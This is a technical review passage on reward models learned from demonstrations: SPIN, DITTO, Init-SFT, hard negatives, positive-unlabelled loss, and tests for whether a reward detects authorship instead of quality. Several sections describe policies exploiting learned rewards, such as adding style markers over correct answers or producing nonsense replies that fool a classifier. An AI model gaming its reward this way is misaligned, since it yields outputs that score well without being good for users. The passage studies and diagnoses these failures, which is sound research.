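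SFT can narrow the quality gap between the model and the demonstrator without narrowing the difference in their habits. Suppose the demonstrator ends half of all answers with an offer of further help, and the model ends a tenth of its answers that way both before and after SFT, whatever the rest of the answer says. With initial-model negatives, A without the offer has a logit of 0.51 and C with the offer has 0, so the better answer still scores higher. With SFT negatives, A without the offer scores −0.41 and C with it scores 0.92, so the offer outweighs the content. In practice, SFT also passes on some of the demonstrator's habits, but a small model can't copy all of a large one's, and the habits it fails to copy make up more of the remaining difference. This is one way source detection can arise, in which a reward model scores signs of authorship instead of quality.

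When the negatives are outputs of the current policy, the classifier trains on the same kind of text it will later score, but its signal fades to zero as the policy comes to match the demonstrator (the row of zeros in the table). Outputs of earlier checkpoints fall between those of the initial model and the current policy. A replay buffer, which mixes stored past outputs with new ones, keeps some of the older signal. In the table, the buffer still separates A from C by 1.50 after the policy has matched the demonstrator. This keeps the reward from going flat, but the reward also keeps pushing the policy towards A when the policy already writes A as often as the demonstrator does.

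Negatives from a separate, weaker model give the largest logits in the table, mostly because that model writes C so often. The gap between A and B is only 0.69, compared with 1.10 when the initial model supplies the negatives. A weaker model can therefore produce a reward that rejects poor answers well but is less useful for choosing between decent ones. The classifier also learns how the demonstrator differs from the weak model, and then has to score a policy whose text it never trained on.

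### Inverse-RLignment: positives from the fine-tuned model

Sun and van der Schaar compared several of these choices on dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing each dialogue. OpenAI's content filter left only 25,600 responses for the 42,500 examples in the harmless training set, while the helpful set kept 42,700 responses for 43,800 examples. They trained GPT-2 on the harmless demonstrations and Google's Gemma 2B on the helpful ones.

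They trained a reward model on each of three datasets. Init-Demo uses the demonstrations as positives and the initial model's outputs as negatives. SFT-Demo uses the same positives, but its negatives are the SFT model's outputs. Init-SFT uses the SFT model's outputs as positives and the initial model's outputs as negatives, so it doesn't use the demonstrations directly. A fourth reward model, trained on the human comparisons in Anthropic's data, served as the benchmark.

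The test was best-of-N on the SFT model's outputs. Publicly available "golden" reward models scored the chosen responses, and the win rate counts how often the chosen response beat the one that the model gives without random sampling. The harmless task gave these results:

| Reward model trained on | Golden score, N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
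| Human comparisons | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |
| Init-Demo | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| SFT-Demo | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |

The SFT model scored 1.79 and GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.70. For both rewards trained on real demonstrations, the selected responses got worse as the number of candidates grew. An uninformative reward would have selected responses at random and kept the score roughly level, so these rewards must have ranked worse responses higher.

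Sun and van der Schaar blame heterogeneity, meaning that GPT-4 and GPT-2 differ in wording and format as well as quality. That is the most likely explanation for Init-Demo. Another explanation for SFT-Demo is that the SFT model's outputs on this task already scored higher on the golden scale, on average, than the demonstrations. A classifier trained to prefer the demonstrations could therefore have learned to prefer worse answers even if it ignored style.

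Init-SFT avoids the difference in authorship because the same network wrote the negatives before fine-tuning and the positives after it. A GPT-4 habit that GPT-2 can't reproduce appears in neither set, so the classifier can't use it. In the three-response example, the ideal Init-SFT logits are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. The reward favours whatever SFT made more common, and optimising against it pushes that change further. When optimisation starts from the SFT model with a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy writes A 77% of the time, more than the demonstrator's 60%, although the reward model was not trained on any demonstrations.

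With this arrangement, the reward model misses whatever SFT failed to learn. If the demonstrator checks the arithmetic in every answer and the fine-tuned model never does, the positives contain no checked arithmetic, so the reward model isn't trained to favour it. It also learns to reward SFT's mistakes. If fine-tuning taught the model to invent details and state them confidently, Init-SFT trains the reward model to prefer answers that do this.

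A trained classifier isn't strictly necessary, since one can compute the probability of a response under both models. Sun and van der Schaar also used $\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y) - \log\pi_0(y)$ directly as the reward, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. This reward scored 2.38 at N = 50, slightly above the classifier's 2.33 but within the reported uncertainty. The classifier's main advantage is that it computes nearly the same quantity without keeping two or three language models in memory, as the direct formula requires.

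They then asked GPT-4 to compare responses. It saw each pair in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 chose it both times. These are the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the method named first:

| Comparison | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with Init-SFT against the SFT model | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Best-of-N with human comparisons against the SFT model | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4 | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1 |
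| Init-SFT against human comparisons | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3 |

Init-SFT beat the preference model on harmlessness and lost to it by a smaller margin on helpfulness. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge here because it also wrote the demonstrations and may favour answers that resemble its own. The golden models don't have this problem, and they also scored Init-SFT higher. However, the preference model was at a disadvantage because it learned from human comparisons of responses by Anthropic's models but had to rank outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-2 or Gemma in best-of-N. Training it on comparisons of the SFT model's own outputs might have made it stronger.

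The strength of the optimisation is also uncertain. Sun and van der Schaar describe the GPT-4 comparison as a test at a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Best-of-N reaches 5.9 nats at N = 1,000, the value for which they give a running time, and would need N of about 60,000 to reach 10. (The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is almost exactly 10, which may be where the figure comes from.)

The models were weak even for 2024. Sun and van der Schaar ran everything on two graphics cards, and they list the 2-billion-parameter cap as a limitation. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-2 probably made their outputs unusually easy to tell apart. A demonstrator closer to the policy would leave fewer signs of which model wrote what, and Init-Demo might then fail less badly. The experiment still shows that changing the dataset, with the same learner and the same demonstrations, can turn a reward that beats a preference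 model into one that does worse than chance.

### Self-play: negatives from the previous round

Some methods choose negatives in similar ways but never build a separate reward model. They use the fact that if a policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward under a KL penalty, that reward must be $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on pairs of responses.

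SPIN, the self-play method from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applies nearly the same loss to demonstrations. In each round, the latest model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts in the demonstration dataset, and its answers become the negatives. The next model minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)\right],$$

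where $y$ is the demonstration, $y'$ is the model's answer and $\lambda$ plays the part of the KL weight. If the minimisation is exact, the new model is the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t(\mu/\pi_t)^{1/\lambda}$, so one round reaches the demonstrator at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$ each round halves the remaining log-ratio. In the example, the first round takes the initial model to (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), as before, and the next two take it to (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) and (0.55, 0.32, 0.13). The formula also implies that the process never settles if $\lambda$ is one half or less, because each round overshoots the demonstrator by at least as much as the model previously fell short. At 0.1, the default setting that Sun and van der Schaar kept for their DPO runs, an exact update would multiply the log-ratio by −9. Self-play at such settings can work only because each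 round stops far short of the minimum. Chen and colleagues advise raising $\lambda$ as the model approaches the demonstrator.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from those dialogues. Four rounds of training raised the model's average on a leaderboard of six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average and the second added 1.32. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. From the second round on, the model also beat one trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

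Fresh negatives seem to account for part of the gain, since training longer in the first round never matched the second round's results. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, though, because the second round also used twice as many model answers. Chen and colleagues kept the previous round's outputs and added the new ones, in effect using a small replay buffer.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, SPIN's training stops only when the model matches the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on performance. They describe the target as human data, but the dialogues in their experiments came from OpenAI's models, so another language model set the ceiling.

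On Sun and van der Schaar's harmless task, the SFT model already had a higher golden score than the demonstrator, GPT-4 (1.79 against 1.70), and three rounds of SPIN gave lower scores, between 1.75 and 1.77. These differences are small, but a method that treats every demonstration as the winner can't detect that the model has overtaken the demonstrator. They also ran DPO once with the initial model's outputs as negatives, and this beat DPO trained on human comparisons on both tasks. So the pairs that made a poor reward model still improved a policy when DPO trained on them directly. This is probably because DPO makes the policy write more like the demonstrator, quality included, whereas best-of-N only picks whichever of the policy's existing outputs has the most signs of the demonstrator.

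### Comparisons between checkpoints

SPIN needs thousands of demonstrations. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) wanted to adapt a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten. With so few demonstrations, pairing each one with the model's latest outputs as negative examples lowers the probability of almost everything except the demonstrations, and the model overfits.

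The DITTO method begins with a short run of SFT and then samples new outputs at intervals during training. It ranks the demonstrations above the latest outputs, the latest outputs above the previous set, and so on back to the first set. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs drawn from this ranking compare a demonstration with a current output, 20% compare a demonstration with an older output, and 10% compare a newer model output with an older one. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, with the SFT model as a fixed reference.

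The pairs between checkpoints are new and play a role similar to Init-SFT. Both responses come from the same network at different stages, so the demonstrator's habits don't directly separate winner from loser. But these pairs add the assumption that each checkpoint is better than the one before. Shaikh and colleagues say that nothing guarantees this, though their models tended to improve in practice. If a checkpoint gets worse, its outputs are still preferred over the better ones from earlier checkpoints, and the error carries into the next round.

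On emails, blog posts and articles by particular authors, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DITTO's average win rate was 11 percentage points above SFT's, 20.2 above SPIN's and 33.4 above that of a model prompted with a few examples. In a study with 16 people writing emails, its advantage over SFT was 12 points. The comparison with SPIN used very few demonstrations, a setting SPIN was not designed for. Personal writing also favours treating demonstrations as winners, because the user wants text that sounds like the author, and a reward that recognises the author's style suits that goal. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where a response can match the style of the demonstrations without being good.

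### Wrong answers that look right

In SPIN and DITTO, the negatives get harder as the model improves. Hard negatives can also be produced deliberately. For mathematical problems, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning. They first trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model received a reward when its response followed the required format and reached a wrong answer, with a bonus for coherent reasoning and for a high score from the reward model. Correct answers received little reward, and broken formatting received a penalty.

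The reward model scored the correct solution higher in 98.89% of 14,181 test pairs. But in the example that Di and colleagues show, it gave the correct solution 3.21, a manufactured wrong solution 3.34, and an ordinary wrong solution, found by sampling and checking, −3.13. The model was nearly perfect on ordinary negatives but still failed on at least some difficult ones, and training a policy on this reward will push it toward those failures. A reward learned from demonstrations could have the same problem even if it has a high AUC against the initial model's outputs.

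To test the negatives, they paired the target model's own correct answers with manufactured wrong ones and ran DPO on models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Averaged over seven benchmarks, this beat reinforcement learning alone for all three models, which no other source of negatives did. The average gain for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 2.03%. One of the three was a Llama model whose negatives came from a Qwen model, so the method still helped when different models wrote the correct and wrong answers. The preferred answers were the model's own checked answers, not an expert's demonstrations, so the experiment shows the value of hard negatives in general but doesn't test them with demonstrations.

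*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) scores each step of a solution by how much it raises the model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. The method samples four wrong answers per problem from the model. When the model keeps getting an easy problem right, the method makes a wrong answer by swapping an operator or flipping a sign.

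Hard negatives help for the same reason Init-SFT helped. When an incorrect solution has the right layout and a similar style, a classifier has little to use except the error.

### Outputs that are as good as the demonstration

A false negative is a model output that the dataset marks as worse than the demonstration even though it is just as good. False negatives do not distort the classifier's estimate of $\mu/\pi$, but they let it lower its loss by using irrelevant differences between equally good texts.

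Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed a different label for the policy's outputs. They treat demonstrations as examples of success and the outputs as unlabelled, an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of outputs that are successes, and assume that those successes follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. The classifier's average loss on the failures then equals its loss on all outputs minus its loss on the successes, and the demonstrations can stand in for the successes:

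$$L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[-\log D] + \max\!\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[-\log(1-D)]\Big\}.$$

The first term asks for high scores on demonstrations. The term in braces estimates the loss on failures, weighted by their share. (The full method lets this term fall slightly below zero to allow for noise in small batches.)

Suppose half of the policy's outputs are good, so $\eta = 0.5$. The classifier gives 0.8 to every demonstration and every good output, and 0.2 to every bad output, which is sensible behaviour. With equal weights on the two sources, the ordinary loss is

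$$0.5(0.223) + 0.5\left(\frac{1.609 + 0.223}{2}\right) = 0.570.$$

Most of this is a charge of 1.609 for each good output that scored 0.8. The positive-unlabelled loss is

$$0.5(0.223) + \big[0.916 - 0.5(1.609)\big] = 0.223,$$

which is exactly what the classifier would pay if someone had told it which outputs were good.

Now suppose that the classifier uses some irrelevant sign of authorship to give the good outputs 0.2 as well. The ordinary loss falls from 0.570 to 0.223, so ordinary training encourages this. In the positive-unlabelled loss, the term in braces becomes $0.223 - 0.805 = -0.582$. A real loss on failures can't be negative, so this value is a sign that the classifier has begun to separate good outputs from demonstrations. Without the maximum, the negative term would lower the total loss, and training would encourage it. When the term falls too low, Xu and Denil's algorithm reverses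 the update to raise it again.

The correction would change an ideal classifier's scores here, but not their order. Minimising the loss without the maximum, separately for each response, gives $D = \eta\mu/\pi$ wherever that is at most 1. With SFT negatives and $\eta = 0.5$, A, B and C get 0.60, 0.50 and 0.25, compared with 0.55, 0.50 and 0.33 from the ordinary classifier. Both scores rise with $\mu/\pi$, so best-of-N would choose the same responses with either. Any benefit must come from how the correction affects the training of a real, imperfect classifier.

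The formula also shows how a wrong $\eta$ causes trouble. The initial model writes A 20% of the time, but if half its outputs were successes distributed like the demonstrations, it would write A at least 30% of the time. In this example, $\eta$ can be at most one third for the initial model and 0.83 for the SFT model. Xu and Denil note that $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed and choose it by trial. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which learns from stored robot data, sets it to 0.5 throughout.

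Xu and Denil compared their method with a heavily regularised version of adversarial imitation on simulated robot tasks with camera images. All the methods did well at making a two-legged figure walk. On lifting an object with a robot arm, Xu and Denil's method learned faster and reached near-expert performance. On stacking two cubes, it outperformed the others by a wide margin but didn't reach the optimum. The ordinary discriminator continued to classify its training demonstrations correctly but increasingly rejected new ones by the same expert, a clear sign of memorisation. The positive-unlabelled version continued to classify both correctly. It worked best on the lifting task at $\eta = 0.5$, while much lower values made it classify everything as failure and much higher ones everything as success.

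The method assumes that the policy's successes follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, which is harder to satisfy with text. If GPT-4's demonstrations are worded differently from a GPT-2 policy's good answers, subtracting the loss on the demonstrations no longer cancels the contribution of the policy's successes. The loss then determines roughly how many outputs should count as successes, and the classifier's own tendencies determine which ones.

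*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) takes a more cautious approach to the same problem in control tasks. A first discriminator scores the unlabelled data, and only the lowest-scoring portion becomes "safe" negatives for the final one. Applied to language models, this rule would remove most false negatives, but it would also discard the convincing wrong answers that Di and colleagues worked hard to create, because both score close to the demonstrations. Di and colleagues could keep those answers because a mathematical problem has an answer to check against. A prompt such as the student's email to a professor has no such check, and a classifier trained only on demonstrations and outputs can't tell a subtly bad reply from one that is as good as the demonstration but worded differently.

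## When does the reward model detect machine-written text instead of judging quality?

A reward model learns to detect the source of a text instead of judging its quality when signs of authorship separate demonstrations from model outputs more easily than quality does. These signs include wording, layout, length, and statistical traces of the sampling method, which a reader may not notice.

### A style marker against a correct answer

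Suppose a response has two features that are independent within each source. One is a style marker, say an opening line that restates the question, which appears in 90% of demonstrations and 10% of model outputs. The other is correctness, and 80% of demonstrations are correct against 60% of outputs. With independent features, the ideal logit is a sum of one term per feature:

| Response | Marker term | Correctness term | Logit |
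|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with marker | 2.20 | 0.29 | 2.48 |
| Wrong, with marker | 2.20 | −0.69 | 1.50 |
| Correct, no marker | −2.20 | 0.29 | −1.91 |
| Wrong, no marker | −2.20 | −0.69 | −2.89 |

Adding the marker, an opening line, to any response raises its score by 4.39, while correcting the response's answer raises it by 0.98. A wrong answer with the marker therefore scores 3.4 points above a correct answer without it. A policy trained against this reward gains more than four times as much from adding the marker as from getting the answer right, and the marker is far easier to learn.

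A real classifier may never reach this ideal. Its loss starts at 0.693, the loss of a coin flip. Using the marker alone lowers the loss to 0.325, whereas using correctness alone lowers it only to 0.669. Once the classifier uses the marker, adding correctness lowers the loss by just 0.009 more. A classifier with too little data to learn this small improvement ignores correctness altogether, but its AUC is only slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.92 when using both features.

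In best-of-N, the marker-only classifier picks a correct answer 60% of the time, the same as picking at random. The ideal classifier does better, but its accuracy falls from 86% at N = 4 to 81% at N = 16, because a larger sample more often contains a marked response that is wrong and no marked response that is right. Neither classifier does worse than chance. For selection to get steadily worse as N grows, as it did with Sun and van der Schaar's Init-Demo reward, the signs of authorship must correlate with lower quality among the model's own outputs, or the demonstrations must be worse than those outputs.

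### Text that fools people but not classifiers

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, kept the language model fixed and changed only how they sampled from it. The model was a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Top-k sampling drew each token from the 40 likeliest, nucleus sampling drew it from the likeliest tokens that together hold 96% of the probability, and unrestricted sampling drew it from the whole vocabulary. For each method they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text classifier, on 250,000 generated excerpts and 250,000 excerpts of web text. They also asked university students, after ten practice examples, to say which excerpts a machine had written. At 192 tokens the results were:

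| Sampling method | Human accuracy | BERT accuracy | BERT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% | 0.99 |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% | 0.89 |
| Unrestricted | 71% | 79% | 0.92 |

The top-k text was the hardest for people to spot and the easiest for the classifier. Cutting out unlikely words removes the odd phrases that people notice, but it makes common words too common, and a classifier can pick that up. Even a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.87 on top-k text, against 0.65 on nucleus text. (The students judged who wrote the text and not how good it was, so the experiment bears on quality only indirectly.)

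The classifiers also learned to detect the sampling method, not only whether a machine wrote the text. The one trained on top-k text was 90% accurate on other top-k text but 44% accurate on unrestricted samples from the same GPT-2. If a developer samples negatives with one setting and later scores responses sampled with another, the reward may reflect the change of setting.

A learned reward can also give a high score to text that no reader would want. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started with a classifier that distinguished human Reddit replies from those of the chatbot DialoGPT. When tested on sampled replies from GPT-3, which were not in its training data, the classifier picked out the human reply only 46% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train a generator to raise the classifier's score. Early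 in this training, a reply to "Why does anything exist?" that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother" fooled the classifier.

They repaired the classifier by alternating attack and defence. Each attack restarted the generator from its original fluent state, and each defence trained the classifier on the outputs of every attacker so far. A second classifier checked that replies fitted the conversation. After about 30 rounds, accuracy stayed above 75% on all the stored attacks, and it rose to 63% on the sampled GPT-3 replies. A version trained only on the latest attacker lost accuracy on earlier ones, falling to 41% in its worst case. The later attackers' replies read more like human writing, although the example from round 40, a muddled reply about Buddhism, is still a poor answer.

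Style is easier to separate from quality in code because tests can check whether the code works. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs, using human fixes as demonstrations. When the discriminator supplied the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes passed the tests no more often than before. Every demonstration shows the size of the edit, but whether an edit is correct depends on what the program does when it runs.

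### What TextGAIL's discriminator had learned

Discriminators sometimes learn about quality. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) trained a discriminator to tell the real endings of short stories from endings written by GPT-2, while GPT-2 learned to write endings that the discriminator scored higher. They then used the discriminator, without further training, on the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the more sensible of two endings to a story. People wrote both endings, so detecting machine-written text doesn't directly help.

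The discriminator chose the correct ending 79.1% of the time. A GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same stories, choosing the ending it assigned higher probability, was correct 69.6% of the time, and a classifier trained on the test's own labelled data reached 92.8%. The discriminator had therefore learned something about which endings make sense from contrasting real endings with generated ones, and had learned more than GPT-2 did from imitation.

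But when Wu and colleagues started the discriminator from random weights instead of from RoBERTa, a pretrained relative of BERT, it scored 51.2%, which is about chance. Demonstrations and outputs alone did not teach it what a sensible ending is. Much of that knowledge came from pretraining, and adversarial training put it to use. The endings were also only about ten words long, which leaves little room for stylistic habits. On news text almost three times as long, TextGAIL did not clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator's reward is worse on longer text.

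### How preference-trained reward models treat human and machine text

If people wrote the demonstrations, a reward model learned from them scores human text above machine text. Bradley–Terry reward models tend to do the opposite. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used the score of an existing 500-million-parameter OpenAssistant reward model, unchanged, to detect machine text. It scored GPT-4's stories above human ones with an AUC of 0.93. The average AUC over stories, news summaries and biomedical text was 0.79, and the gap between machine and human scores was smaller for biomedical text, where experts had written the human versions. They attribute the higher machine scores to developers training language models to maximise estimated preference, which leads the models' text to score above human text.

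This could mean that readers prefer machine text, and some do. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found, across several languages, that annotators favoured human text when they could clearly tell who had written it and otherwise tended to favour machine text. A reward that detects human authorship is therefore a poor guide to what readers like when they don't know the author.

Reward models' preference for machine text is still partly their own error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of responses correlated at +0.36 with the choices of preference models and at −0.12 with those of people.

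Preference-trained models respond less to the style of particular authors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared scores for eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that familiarity with a model's style accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. These are small correlations, found in reward models whose training labels did not directly depend on who wrote the text, whereas in demonstration data the author determines the label.

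### Why a high AUC can go with poor ranking

The marker in the earlier example only slightly distorts comparisons among the model's own outputs, because the model uses it so seldom that two outputs usually both lack it. Real authors differ in many small ways, and small differences distort these comparisons more.

Keep correctness at 80% against 60%, and replace the marker with many weak, independent habits, each present in 55% of demonstrations and 45% of outputs. Nobody reading a single response would notice one of them. For the ideal classifier, a normal approximation gives:

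| Number of weak habits | AUC, demonstrations against outputs | Chance that a correct output outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 71% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 60% |

As the number of habits grows, the classifier gets better at distinguishing machine-written text from demonstrations but worse at judging quality. Each output uses about half the habits by chance, and these chance differences add up to more than the 0.98 that separates a right answer from a wrong one. A very high AUC should therefore worry a developer unless the model's outputs are plainly bad.

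Wiliński and colleagues report a gap between how well a classifier separates demonstrations from negatives and how well it selects better answers. They trained one classifier on answers to adults and another on answers to children, using GPT-5.1's answers as demonstrations and the open model GPT-OSS-20B's as negatives. On unseen prompts, the AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. In best-of-16, a language-model judge preferred the selected answer to a random other candidate in 54.1% of decided cases for adults (95% interval 48.8% to 59.3%, which includes 50%) and 62.7% for children. They note that the 16 candidates were much alike, which would limit the improvement from even a perfect reward.

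### Tests a developer can run

The most direct test compares responses from a single source. The developer samples several answers per prompt from the policy, grades them with a method not used in training, and measures how often the reward ranks the better answer first. Answers to mathematics and coding problems are easy to grade. In the marker example, the classifier that learned only the marker scores 50% on this test and the ideal one scores 91%, although their AUCs against demonstrations differ by 0.02. Running the same test within the demonstrations also helps if some of them contain known errors.

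As a baseline, one can fit a classifier to character count alone, which takes almost no compute, and compare its AUC with that of the full reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four other features that could be added to this baseline: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. If these simple features nearly match the full model, the full model probably relies on them or on something equally shallow. If they do much worse, the full model may still rely on shallow features, since these five would miss the 200 habits in the table above. Length can also be a real part of quality, so a correlation between reward and length among the policy's own outputs is stronger evidence of a problem when independent grades show no such correlation.

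Swapping styles between sources directly tests whether style affects the reward model's scores. One rewrites a model's wrong answer in the demonstrator's style and a demonstration in the model's style, keeps the content the same, and records how the scores change. In the marker example, swapping the style changes the score by 4.39 and correcting the answer changes it by 0.98. The ratio of these changes can be used to measure source detection. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) ran a test of this kind on preference-trained reward models, with texts in White Mainstream English and in African American Language. Every model predicted preferences less accurately on the African American Language texts, by 0.04 on average. The rewrites also need to be checked, because a rewriter can alter the content or leave its own marks.

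The most direct test is whether the reward model agrees with independent human labels, and the other tests approximate this one. Labelling 200 pairs of policy outputs is enough to measure that agreement to within about 7 percentage points. Annotators should not know which system wrote each output, because *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found that recognising the author shifted people's preferences. The pairs should not set a demonstration against a policy output, because the reward model can agree with people on all such pairs by recognising the demonstrator.

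Ippolito and colleagues' transfer results suggest also scoring outputs sampled at a different temperature. If the average reward shifts sharply but readers see no change in quality, the reward model is responding to the sampling settings.

### Remedies

Sun and van der Schaar took positives and negatives from the same model family, using outputs from before and after SFT. This removes the habits that the model can't copy but leaves the ones it picks up easily during SFT. Suppose SFT raises the marker's frequency in the model's outputs from 10% to 70% and correctness from 60% to 65%. A classifier trained on outputs from before and after SFT gives the marker a weight of 3.04 and correctness 0.21, a ratio of about 14 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 when the positives were real demonstrations. The method works when SFT improves quality faster than it transfers mannerisms.

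Another approach restricts the classifier's input. Wiliński and colleagues give it only eight named features, and Damani and colleagues use summaries of stories because a discriminator given the full text focused on length. These restrictions hide cues the developer anticipated, but they also hide any error that the features or summary leave out. A permitted feature can also become a shortcut, as length can in Wiliński and colleagues' list.

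An information bottleneck tries to do this without a hand-made list. The classifier compresses each response into a noisy code $Z$, and training adds a charge for the information that the code carries about the response $Y$:

$$\ell(D) + \gamma\, I(Z;Y).$$

As a rough guide, the code keeps a feature if the amount it reduces the loss, divided by the information it takes up, exceeds $\gamma$. This ratio is 0.53 for the marker (0.37 nats divided by 0.69), 0.04 for correctness, and 0.007 for a weak habit. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.02 would drop the weak habits and keep correctness, as a developer wants, but any $\gamma$ large enough to drop the marker would also drop correctness. Bottlenecks should therefore help against many faint cues and do harm where one strong cue dominates, so a developer needs to know which case applies before setting $\gamma$.

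Style-matched rewriting uses a model to reword text and remove cues to whether a person or a machine wrote it. Rewording only the demonstrations or only the outputs is not enough. When Lee, Tack and Shin paraphrased GPT-4 Turbo's text with a separate 3-billion-parameter model, the AUC of their detector, a fine-tuned reward model, fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. If the same model rewords both the demonstrations and the outputs, its style appears in both and largely cancels out. However, a good rewriter may also correct mistakes in the outputs, which shrinks the quality difference the classifier is supposed to learn.

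### Do surface cues wear out?

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, doubt that source detection is a lasting obstacle. They retrain a language-model judge alongside the policy, and they expect the policy to copy the surface features of the demonstrations first. Those features would then no longer distinguish the policy's outputs from the demonstrations, so the judge would have to rely on deeper ones.

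The marker example partly supports this. Once the policy uses the marker in 90% of its outputs, the marker's term in the logit is zero. The AUC drops to 0.60, and using correctness now lowers the classifier's loss by 0.024, up from 0.009. But this requires the developer to keep retraining the classifier, and the policy must be able to produce the marker. If a small model can't reproduce a large model's phrasing, the classifier can keep using that phrasing as a cue. The classifier must also be able to recognise a correct answer, which in TextGAIL depended on pretraining.

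Bou and colleagues' results are consistent with that last condition. Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator's reward alone barely raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown-Code, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. On the same task, Bou and colleagues' policy, trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, overtook models trained on verified correctness after 4,000 steps. The two experiments differ in more than judge size, but Bou and colleagues also varied judge size with the policy fixed and found larger judges gave better rewards.

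However, these tasks don't test how surface cues stop distinguishing machine-written text from demonstrations. The answers are numbers, expressions or chemical formulas, formats that Bou and colleagues chose partly because they leave little room for style. For abstracts of grant proposals, where style can vary more, they instead measured whether judges could tell generated text from real abstracts. They report that scientists and language-model judges found this harder with the trained policy's text than with text from leading commercial models. This shows that the policy's text came to resemble the demonstrations closely enough to mislead experts, but not whether the proposed research was any good.

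## How well do these rewards rank responses compared with Bradley–Terry reward models?

Researchers have answered this question only indirectly, because they mostly compare rewards learned from demonstrations with other methods that use only demonstrations. On the first version of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, one such reward ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, while the best preference-trained models had passed 90% by the end of 2024. Policies trained on rewards learned from demonstrations have improved more than you would expect from this gap, partly because a reward that ranks responses less accurately can train a better policy.

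### Three ways to measure a reward

The most common measure is accuracy on preference comparisons that the reward model did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it for a set $S$ of comparisons as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big],$$

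where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. A reward that gives every response the same score gets 50%.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much, so a rare but serious error may have little effect on it. Suppose a reward model scores outputs with a certain phrase far too high, and 1% of a policy's outputs contain that phrase. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such output, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But a sample of 64 outputs has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and best-of-64 then selects an output with the phrase.

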